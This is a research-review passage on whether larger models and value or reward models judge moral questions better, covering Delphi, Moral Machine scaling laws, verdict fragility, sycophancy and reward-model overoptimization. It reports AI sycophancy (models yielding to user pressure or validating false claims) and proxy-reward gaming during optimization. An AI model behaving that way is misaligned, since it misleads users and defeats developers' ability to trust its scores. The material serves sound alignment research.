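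Some strange errors also don't show up in average accuracy. For one task, Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with the Bradley-Terry loss to score how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. The model gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. Those scores imply a 98% probability that a typical person would prefer winning $100,000 to winning $101,101. The model also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident, and seeing many starving people above seeing one starving child. Yet it correctly gave higher scores to saving more lives, from 1,000 up to a million. It had probably learned something narrower than "more of a good thing is better", because a model that understood that rule would not usually misrank the prizes.

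BERT-base made a similar error. It gave a 55% chance that "I advised Lauren to get her ovaries sterilized to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong, but only 46% when the name was Ruth. The paper doesn't run the same probes on models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether such errors fade with scale. A related test measured how well three of the models could use their own uncertainty to distinguish contentious dilemmas from clear ones. Chance was 50%, and BERT-large scored 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%, so the most accurate model, ALBERT-xxlarge, was the worst at detecting disagreement.

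### Delphi and the value of moral training data

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* gives a cleaner comparison of sizes, between two versions of the ethics model Delphi trained on the same 1.4 million judgments. Both are built on the language model T5, one with about 770 million weights and the other with 11 billion. On held-out judgments, the larger model correctly separated bad acts from the rest 93.3% of the time, and the smaller 91.5%. When the models also had to separate good acts from those that are a matter of personal discretion, the larger scored 80.4% and the smaller 80.0%. With about fourteen times as many weights, the larger model made about a fifth fewer errors on the easier task and only slightly fewer on the harder one.

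Those cases came from the same collection as the training data. To test Delphi beyond it, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi, with 11 billion weights, judged 88.7% of the situations correctly. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a few examples in the prompt, got at most 75.4% right. A model trained on moral judgments can therefore beat one sixteen times larger without that training. But the test doesn't show how much size contributes to judging new contexts, because nobody ran the smaller T5 on these situations.

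*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, added two later OpenAI models to the comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched about 79% of the held-out judgments without any examples, and Delphi matched 92.8%. Part of Delphi's lead must come from learning the conventions of these raters, who were mostly educated white Americans. Knowing those conventions would not necessarily help it match other people's judgments.

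The variety of the training cases also mattered. Jiang and colleagues' model scored 87.1% when trained only on simple acts such as "speaking", and 89.7% when trained on a set one seventh as large that also included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The smaller set had examples of how context changes a verdict, which adding more context-free acts could not provide.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* also compares three models with 11 billion weights each: the plain T5, a version further trained on commonsense questions, and Delphi, which builds on that version. The researchers fine-tuned each model on only 100 examples per ETHICS task. Averaged over the five tasks, the three scored 41.0%, 49.1% and 60.1% on the Test set and 31.7%, 39.2% and 47.5% on the Hard Test set. Delphi had already been trained on some of the commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, but it also scored highest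 on the other four tasks. Its 19-point lead over the plain T5 on the Test set, with no difference in size, is about four times what BERT gained from tripling in size.

Even so, Delphi handled quantities poorly, much like RoBERTa-large. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful.

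Small changes in wording also affected Delphi's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues gave it about 8,000 statements that a certain group has a certain human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them overall and 6% of those about people's wealth or class. With "should have" in place of "have", it rejected only 0.2%. A developer testing Delphi for bias against the poor would therefore get different results depending on the verb, though the difference is defensible because poor people in some places do lack rights they ought to have. Further training on queries that Delphi had got wrong roughly halved both rates without changing the model's size.

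### Closeness to human choices in accident dilemmas

The widest range of model sizes is in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026). Takemoto tested 75 configurations of language models, with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion weights, on dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which had collected 40 million human decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

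Each scenario varies nine factors, such as the number of people at risk, their age, and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changes the probability that the model spares someone. If a model spares the larger group 80% of the time and the smaller group 20% of the time, the value for number is 0.6. The nine values for a model, m, and the corresponding human averages, h, then give a distance:

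D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

In an earlier study of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), GPT-4's values differed from the human ones by about 0.3 on five factors and by 0.4 on a sixth. Even if GPT-4 matched people exactly on the other three factors, its distance from them would be √(5 × 0.3² + 0.4²), or about 0.78.

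Across the 75 configurations, distance fell with the number of weights, S, roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

Multiplying the number of weights S by ten multiplies the distance D from the human averages by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, a reduction of about 21%. Halving the distance takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many weights, which is nearly the whole range that Takemoto tested.

Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance (R² = 0.50). In Takemoto's simplest model that allows for differences between families, a typical deviation from the trend is about as large as the change from a tenfold difference in size. A developer choosing between two models therefore can't safely assume that the larger one's judgments are closer to people's. Release date did not improve the prediction once size was included, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to show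 much.

Takemoto also compared ordinary models with ones that write out extended reasoning before they answer, and found that reasoning can make up for some of a small model's lack of size. His fitted coefficients imply that reasoning reduces distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion weights, 20% for one with 10 billion and 9% for one with 100 billion, with the benefit disappearing at around 550 billion. Having ten times as many weights reduces distance by about 14% for models that reason, compared with 24% for the others.

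### Why closer to the average need not mean better

These are chat models, not value models, and they weren't trained on Moral Machine decisions for this test. The result is therefore evidence about where a value model would start, before it is trained on moral judgments. It suggests that a larger pretrained model, after ordinary chat training, already weighs these factors somewhat more like people do. It doesn't show that a larger model would learn more from a given set of moral judgments.

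Size itself may not be the cause, because larger models usually also get more training data and computing power. Takemoto notes that separating these factors would take controlled experiments that are impractical at this scale. Comparing BERT-large with RoBERTa-large shows how much pretraining data alone can matter. The sizes given for the GPT and Claude models are outsiders' estimates, because the developers don't publish the actual figures.

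The same distance from human preferences can also reflect quite different errors. A model that gives a consideration twice the weight people give it can be as far from them as one that ignores it. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that some small models got the direction of a preference wrong. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters tended to spare the smaller group, and three other small Llama models tended to spare men, where people slightly favor women. GPT-4 usually had the right direction but went too far, with values above 0.9 for sparing more people and for sparing humans over pets, where the human values are about 0.6. But Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of Anthropic's original Claude 3 models, also reversed some average human preferences, favoring passengers over pedestrians and people of lower status over those of higher status.

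Updates could also change a model's preferences abruptly. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), while a later version favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). Both values are far from the human average of 0.1, so measuring only the distance from that average would miss most of the change.

Some human averages are poor moral guides. People in the Moral Machine experiment tended to spare those who had higher status or were physically fit. A model that gave no weight to status or fitness would match the human average less closely, although many people would reject both preferences on reflection. The human data also came mostly from Western countries.

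A model's closeness to the human average also doesn't show how reliable it is. Suppose that in every relevant dilemma, 80% of people would spare the larger group, which gives a human value of 0.6. A model that picked the larger group at random 80% of the time would match people perfectly on this factor, but if asked the same question twice, it would contradict itself 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). A model that always sided with the majority would never contradict itself, but it would score 1.0, which is 0.4 too high.

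Takemoto reports that larger models cluster more tightly around the trend and calls them more reliable. The tighter clustering means that larger models of similar size differ less from one another, but researchers have to ask a single model about the same dilemma more than once to find out whether its verdicts are steady.

### The same conflict in different words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

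Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a short remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four models then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answered that they could not decide. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict, and how often three runs on the unedited post gave differing verdicts.

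| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits cause no more flips than the models' own randomness, but the edits probably do sway GPT-4.1, the steadier model, a little. The last column counts any disagreement among three runs, while the others compare a single new verdict with the majority of three. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, a single new run will differ from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree. For GPT-4.1, randomness would therefore cause flips in 1.3% to 2.6% of cases, well below the 7.3% seen with surface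 edits. For DeepSeek, the range would be 4.5% to 8.9%, so randomness could explain its 8.2%.

The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect, but perspective may not be the main reason. The original posts were already in the first person, and rewriting them in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person, so most of the effect appears without any change of narrator. Both kinds of rewrite removed the forum's language and changed the question put to the model, so the models may have treated the originals as a familiar genre with its own habits of judging. A value model trained on forum posts could likewise learn how that forum assigns blame, and then judge the nurse's lie to her patient differently when the lie is described in a case report.

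Flips were more common in unclear cases. Verdicts that blamed both sides changed about half the time, while verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 8.9% of the time. Edits also had the most effect in cases where models wavered without any edit. Some flips are therefore a sign that a single verdict is the wrong output for a dilemma on which reasonable people differ. However, 58% of all flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which would matter to someone asking for advice.

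Changing the instructions affected verdicts as much as changing the story did. On 100 unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Without instructions to judge, the models gave open-ended advice, which a classifier sorted into the same categories; 55% of the resulting verdicts differed from the originals. This instability affects generative judges most. A value model with a linear head always gives its verdict in the same way, so the order of verdict and explanation can't affect it, but its verdict can still change with how the story is told.

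Four models using extended reasoning still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on a sample of 1,200 posts and rewrites. That is higher than the 12.4% average for all the edits above, but the comparison is unfair to the reasoning models because the sample was chosen to include more of the fragile verdicts. Reasoning brought small models noticeably closer to human averages in Takemoto's study, but it left a lot of instability here.

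These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the four main models come from four different companies and two of them have unpublished sizes. Qwen2.5-72B, the smaller of the two models with published sizes, was the least stable of the four under point-of-view edits but slightly more stable than the others under persuasion.

### Flip rates within model families

The best comparison of how stable moral judgments are across model sizes comes from models that take both images and text. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models from seven families on photographs with a short description. Each model judged whether the behavior was morally acceptable. They then tried to change its judgment in five ways and succeeded 40.3% of the time on average.

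Three of the five methods are closest to what a value model might encounter. In user denial, a simulated user rejects the verdict up to five times in a row. In false justification, the prompt includes an invented cultural, historical or legal excuse. In the third, the researchers add a symbol to the image, such as a green checkmark or a red cross. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over the study's three moral domains. The last column covers all five methods, adding one that forces the opening words of the model's answer and one that puts the false justification in the image.

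| Family (billions of weights) | User denial | False justification | Symbols | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 → 32) | 71.7% → 88.3% | 51.8% → 40.3% | 25.7% → 6.4% | 54.4% → 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (2 → 30) | 81.1% → 70.7% | 36.7% → 49.5% | 18.9% → 23.2% | 48.4% → 52.6% |
| InternVL3 (2 → 38) | 51.1% → 13.9% | 41.5% → 48.1% | 20.2% → 6.6% | 36.1% → 31.4% |
| InternVL3.5 (4 → 38) | 69.2% → 16.6% | 52.3% → 51.4% | 9.1% → 16.5% | 38.5% → 30.1% |
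| LLaVA-1.5 (7 → 13) | 91.0% → 72.3% | 41.0% → 28.1% | 1.9% → 8.7% | 38.0% → 39.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7 → 34) | 96.8% → 16.8% | 22.1% → 36.0% | 0.5% → 11.1% | 35.0% → 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4 → 27) | 78.3% → 89.8% | 41.5% → 36.5% | 13.3% → 7.4% | 49.2% → 44.3% |

In Liu and colleagues' data, the largest model gave in to user denial more often than the smallest in only two families, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and less often in the other five. They emphasize the first pattern, that larger models can be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Within Qwen3-VL, the rate of giving in fell from 81.1% at 2 billion weights to 55.8% at 8 billion, then rose to 70.7% at 30 billion, possibly because the 30-billion-weight model activates only about 3 billion of its weights at a time.

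In both InternVL families, the flip rate under user denial falls steadily and substantially as models get larger. InternVL3's rate was 51.1% with 2 billion weights, 27.1% with 8 billion, 25.5% with 14 billion and 13.9% with 38 billion. The even larger drop in LLaVA-1.6 is weaker evidence, because its largest model is built on a different language model from the two smaller ones. The largest InternVL models flipped 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 90% for the largest Gemma model, which suggests that training after pretraining determines whether a large model keeps its answer when a user denies it.

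Invented excuses are a harder test because they resemble the real context that a good judge should consider. Model size had no consistent effect on this test. The largest model was clearly less stable than the smallest in three families, clearly more stable in three, and about the same in InternVL3.5. A model that understands arguments better can also be better at finding merit in a bad one, but the study doesn't test whether this is why some large models were less stable.

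Over all five methods, the largest model flipped less than the smallest in five of the seven families, by 3 to 8 points. This is a weak tendency toward greater stability, and the largest models in those families still flipped at least 28% of the time. Larger models have therefore agreed better with people fairly consistently, but they have been more stable only in some families and against some kinds of pressure. The effect of size on stability has not been measured for written dilemmas like those van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

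A low flip rate can be misleading. The smallest LLaVA-1.6 model changed only 0.5% of its verdicts when symbols appeared on the image, the best result in the table. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to recognize what is in an image. The same model changed 96.8% of its verdicts when a user objected. A small value model may likewise keep its verdicts because it doesn't detect an edit, and it will then also keep them when the edit changes what is right.

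## When a capable model applies the wrong concept

A man has gambled away the family savings and asks a chatbot whether he has to tell his wife. One answer tells him to do it tonight, while a second tells him that he is a loving husband and can wait until he has won some of the money back. A value model might score the second answer higher because it lacks the concept of deceiving someone by staying silent, and so can distinguish the answers mainly by tone. Or it might detect the deception but base its score on something else, such as how supportive the answer sounds.

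The verdict is the same whether a model lacks the right concept or scores by a rival one, but the remedy differs. The first model needs broader pretraining or many more judgments. The second needs comparisons in which the two concepts favor different answers, and making it larger may only make it better at applying the rival. The largest *WorldPM* model sometimes did worse than a smaller one at preferring harmless answers. It may have been scoring by a rival concept if it had mainly become better at recognizing helpful answers.

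### Measuring what a model could have judged correctly

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed a measure called elicitation that helps to tell the two errors apart:

El = S / T.

S is the model's accuracy on a new kind of case after training only on other kinds. T is its accuracy on that same kind when training includes examples of it, and serves as an estimate of how well the model can judge such cases. Clymer and colleagues usually got a higher T by training on the new kind alone, with at most 650 examples.

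Suppose researchers train two value models on disputes about money and chores, then test them on 100 cases about medical secrets.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after training on money and chores (S) | 66 | 72 |
| Correct after training on medical secrets too (T) | 74 | 96 |
| Elicitation (S / T) | 89% | 75% |
| Errors that remain after the extra training | 26 | 4 |
| Errors that the extra training removes | 8 | 24 |

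The large model is more accurate but has lower elicitation. Most of its errors are on cases it could have judged correctly, whereas the small model errs mostly on cases it can't judge. Accuracy alone is enough to justify preferring the large model, but it doesn't show how much better that model could be.

Elicitation is too high for weak models, because guessing between two answers already gives 50% accuracy. Subtracting 50 points from both S and T gives an elicitation of 67% for the small model and 48% for the large one, so the small model still scores higher. Training on the new kind of case may also teach the model something it did not know, which would make T too high. Clymer and colleagues suspected this when a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights reached 99% on logic puzzles after brief training.

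### Good scores for the wrong reason

Clymer and colleagues tested reward models built on LLaMA, an early family of open language models. In each of 69 tests, they trained a model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. Most of these shifts were large, such as a change of skill, language or difficulty. After training on Python programming instructions, the 30-billion-weight model chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, an elicitation of 87%. The model seemed to have learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

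The other tests checked for particular misunderstandings, often using cases where a typical internet writer would answer wrongly. In one, the user asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in all capitals, but mentions that using capitals would earn $100. The table shows some results for the 30-billion-weight model. The last column gives the accuracy of an untrained baseline that picks the answer to which the language model gives the higher probability per word.

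| Trained on | Tested on | S | T | Elicitation | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Refusing a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% | 50% | 48.3% |
| Python | Giving a wrong answer on request | 42.4% | 95.2% | 45% | 18.4% |
| Python | Avoiding common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% | 63% | 40.7% |
| US history | Being unhelpful on request | 12.4% | 100% | 12% | 13.8% |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Avoiding an intuitive wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% | 13% | 36.8% |
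| Visual pattern puzzles | Not repeating a user's mistake | 94.4% | 96.8% | 98% | 51.6% |

The values of T show that the model could learn all these distinctions. An accuracy of 12% is also far below chance, so the model was consistently applying another standard, probably something like "this is a helpful answer". As the last row shows, a probe designed to expose an error doesn't always find one.

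These tests measure instruction following, and few involve morality. But the same failure would easily occur in moral advice, because there, too, the answer that most resembles ordinary helpful writing is usually good, though occasionally terrible.

### Why likely text scored well

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the baseline in the table always picks the answer with lower perplexity. Across the tests, the trained reward model agreed with this baseline 70% of the time but chose the right answer only 66% of the time. It therefore predicted which answer had lower perplexity more accurately than it predicted which answer followed the instruction.

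This is odd, because the last layer of such a reward model starts from random weights. Nothing in the design makes high-probability text score high, and reversing the training labels would reverse the scores. Lack of ability doesn't explain the result either, since T was close to 100% on most tests and barely correlated with S.

The model could have learned low perplexity as a shortcut, since the likelier answer was the better one 78% of the time in the training data for the large shifts. If so, it should have relied on perplexity more after training on data where the shortcut worked better, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind (a correlation of 0.2). They suggest instead, on evidence they call weak, that training picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, and that these features also tend to make text likelier.

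### What improved with size

The researchers repeated the tests with models of about 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. Accuracy on the large shifts rose with model size, and faster than the baseline's did. Accuracy on the probes stayed flat on average, which could hide gains on some probes and losses on others.

The larger models relied more on perplexity, and their errors overlapped more with the baseline's as they grew. The researchers had expected them to rely on it less, because their accuracy was pulling away from the baseline's. The larger models made fewer errors on the large shifts, but a larger share of their remaining errors were of the kind that likely text produces.

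The models also tended to fail on the same tests regardless of size. Accuracy across the 69 tests correlated at 0.95 between the 13- and 30-billion-weight models and at 0.74 between the 3- and 30-billion-weight models. Within this tenfold range, a developer could have found most of the large model's weaknesses by testing a small one. These models are now old, and the result is only weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

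### Values that come with the base model

A rival concept can come from a model's pretraining rather than from the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, by having them score many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work that scored every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, a Gemma-based reward model ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

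To test for a broader pattern, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' word lists for agency (such as success and ability) and communion (such as friendship and family). They asked the models 27 versions of the question about the best thing and 27 about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the "best" questions, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

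The results for a second set of lists, based on moral foundations, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher for "best", while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the ranking did not reverse for "worst", so a preference for the words themselves may explain part of the difference.

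Christian and colleagues traced the difference between agency and communion back to the probabilities that the underlying language models give these words. It was already there in the versions that had received only pretraining. They then compared chat versions of the two families directly. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

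A positive score means that Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to produce. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is about 0.76. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the ratio is larger, but the score is only about 0.0000035.

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion weights) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion). The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. This could be because larger models hold their values more strongly, but the gap would also grow if larger models put more of their probability on their most likely answer.

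The researchers also trained their own reward models, with identical settings, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. When the researchers varied the amount of data from another source, roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, which leaned even further toward communion than Gemma, still differed from both after that many comparisons. Another group's pair of reward models, trained with regularization to preserve the language model's internal features, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

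These training runs varied the amount and source of data but not model size, so they can't show whether a larger reward model would need more comparisons to lose its inherited values. They also adjusted only a small share of the weights, and training all of them might have removed more of those values.

Neither "love" nor "freedom" is wrong, but the raters didn't choose between them, and the choice could matter in a case their comparisons don't settle. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. Two value models trained on the same raters' comparisons might favor different answers because their base models were trained on different text. One-word answers are weak evidence about such dilemmas, but they show that a developer who picks a base model also picks some values.

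### Agreement as a rival concept

Agreeing with the user is the rival concept that researchers have most often expected to grow with model size. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models a user's opinion and asked whether they shared it. Large pretrained models tended to agree, and training on human feedback neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

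*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later results were mixed. Another group found that sycophancy grew with size in Google's PaLM models. But OpenAI's pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on them. Only some later models, further trained to follow instructions, clearly agreed with the user.

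For a value model, the question is not whether it gives in to a user but whether it scores agreeable answers too highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this to the comparison data. They consider pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters pick the endorsement with probability P, the bias in the data is

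B = average of log [P / (1 − P)] over such pairs.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the learned reward favors endorsement on average exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even if raters usually prefer endorsement, because a few cases where they almost all prefer correction can outweigh many mild preferences for endorsement. Suppose raters pick endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it would get someone hurt. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth, so their average, B, is about −0.1 and the reward slightly favors correction.

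The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any reward. Even a perfect learner would therefore learn a biased reward from biased raters, and extra capacity would not remove the bias. Extra capacity might even make the model reproduce the bias more exactly, although Shapira and colleagues did not test that. They did test how public reward models score answers to factual questions where the user suggests something false. For roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, answers written to agree with the user got a higher average score than answers written to correct the user.

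The extent of raters' bias is less clear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three preference datasets by how much they validated the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

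For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, however, preferred answers were more validating by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less validating by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The gambler who says his silence protects his wife would find much more support among Chatbot Arena voters than among raters in the other two datasets.

Even unbiased raters could teach a model to favor agreement. Users are often right, so raters often have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with the user, and "agreement is good" is a simpler rule than "agree when the claim is sound". Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they examined only the labels and did not train reward models on them.

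### Does sycophancy still grow with size?

The claim that sycophancy grows with model size no longer holds as a general rule, but there is little direct evidence on value models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy persists in five reward models, including some of the best. Removing a single direction from a model's hidden representation reduced length bias, but this method was not effective against sycophancy. The model's representation of sycophancy seems to be mixed with other information about what makes an answer good.

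Most of the evidence on model size comes from chat models. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models abandoned correct answers less often when a user stated a wrong opinion, though they were no better at correcting their own errors. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) also found less sycophancy in larger models when users kept pressing. In the tests on moral photographs, the largest model likewise gave in to repeated denials less often than the smallest in five of seven families.

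Some models, however, become more sycophantic as their capacity grows. This was true of most of the models in *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025), which take images as well as text, though most also became less swayed by appeals to authority. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites an evaluation of twelve models in which the components of sycophancy grew with capacity. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 followed none. The suggested reason is that it takes skill to build a plausible route to a wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed 24% to 32% of wrong hints.

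Some of the conflict comes from the tests' different definitions of sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on a test of agreement with users' factual positions, but as the least on a test that covers emotional validation and taking the user's side in moral conflicts. A trend with model size on the first kind of test therefore may not hold on the second, which is closer to what a moral value model has to judge.

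Yao and colleagues identify a further problem with counting changed answers. Before the user suggests an answer, the model's own answer has a lead over it, measured in log-odds. The suggestion reduces this lead by an amount they call the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a user's suggestion has a push of 2 on both a small and a large model. If the small model starts with a lead of 1 and the large one with a lead of 3, only the small model switches. The large model looks less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both equally. On a moral question where its lead was also 1, the large model would switch too. Larger models have learned more facts, so larger leads could explain much of their apparent resistance on factual tests.

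All 13 models that Yao and colleagues tested had 7 or 8 billion weights, so the study did not compare models of different sizes. It found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most models with training beyond pretraining changed firm answers about as often as weak ones. Models with only pretraining largely kept their answers when a user objected without naming an alternative, but they already deferred to claims in the question and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source.

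None of these studies trained value models of several sizes on moral comparisons with a known bias toward agreement. Until one does, the best guess is that size helps when the user is wrong about a fact, but that the raters matter more than size when the user is wrong about a moral question.

### Getting at the displaced concept

A value model's base model learns the concept of deceiving someone by silence in pretraining. Without that concept, a few thousand judgments could hardly teach the value model to recognize such deception in a new setting. But the base model also learns the concept of a supportive reply, and if the honest answer was usually the supportive one in the training comparisons, they are consistent with either concept. A larger base model may represent both concepts more clearly, so its size alone doesn't determine which one the value model will use to score replies.

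A model that applies the wrong concept often still represents the right one. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) disabled certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. This made the models much less sycophantic and left their factual accuracy largely intact. The models had encoded the right answers but had repeated the user's opinion instead.

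Clymer and colleagues tried to get reward models to apply the intended concept without the usual training. They scored answers by comparing the network's internal activity with its average activity on good and bad examples. On their 15 hardest tests, this improved on the perplexity baseline by an average of 12 points of elicitation, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Reaching the model's full ability would have meant a gain of 48 points over the same baseline. On six of the 15 tests, the method did about as well as guessing or worse.

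Adding the right training cases can help much more than using a larger base model. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of 650 training examples with examples of the target type, the model's behavior on the target changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. A few comparisons in which the kind-sounding answer does harm could likewise help more in the case of the gambler's wife.

Adding counterexamples to the training data did not correct a model's preference for short answers. The model had trained on data where the better answer was shorter, and it kept preferring short answers even when 10% of its examples showed the opposite. Its training loss still fell almost to zero, so it had probably memorized the exceptions. The method also requires a developer to know which rival concept to test for, and researchers found the preference for "Freedom" over "Love" only because they had scored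 an entire vocabulary.

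## What happens when a language model is optimized against the value model

A value model that applies the wrong concept does limited harm while it only scores answers that turn up by chance. The harm grows when a developer uses its scores to choose or train a chatbot's answers, because optimizing for high scores favors answers the value model overrates as well as good ones.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 replies a chatbot might write to the gambler contains a phrase that the value model scores far too highly. If the chatbot writes 1,000 replies and the value model is used to pick the best, there is a 63% chance that the chosen reply contains the phrase. Picking the highest score makes the value model's mistake likely to affect the result, even though its accuracy on random replies is still excellent.

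Overoptimization occurs when further search keeps raising the score but makes the answers worse. Measuring it requires two scores. The proxy reward comes from the learned model that guides the search, and the gold reward comes from the standard that this model is meant to track.

### Two ways to search

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a question, the value model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

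In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the value model scores it, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the language model may write answers that the original model would almost never have produced.

KL distance measures how far either method has moved the answers from those of the original language model. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, averaged over the new answers. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 100, the distance is log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, researchers normally use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula gives an upper bound and not always the exact value.

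### Rise and fall of the gold reward

Asking people to judge every optimized answer would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead of human judges. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

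The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance and the gold reward starts at zero, the gold reward for best-of-n sampling follows

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d).

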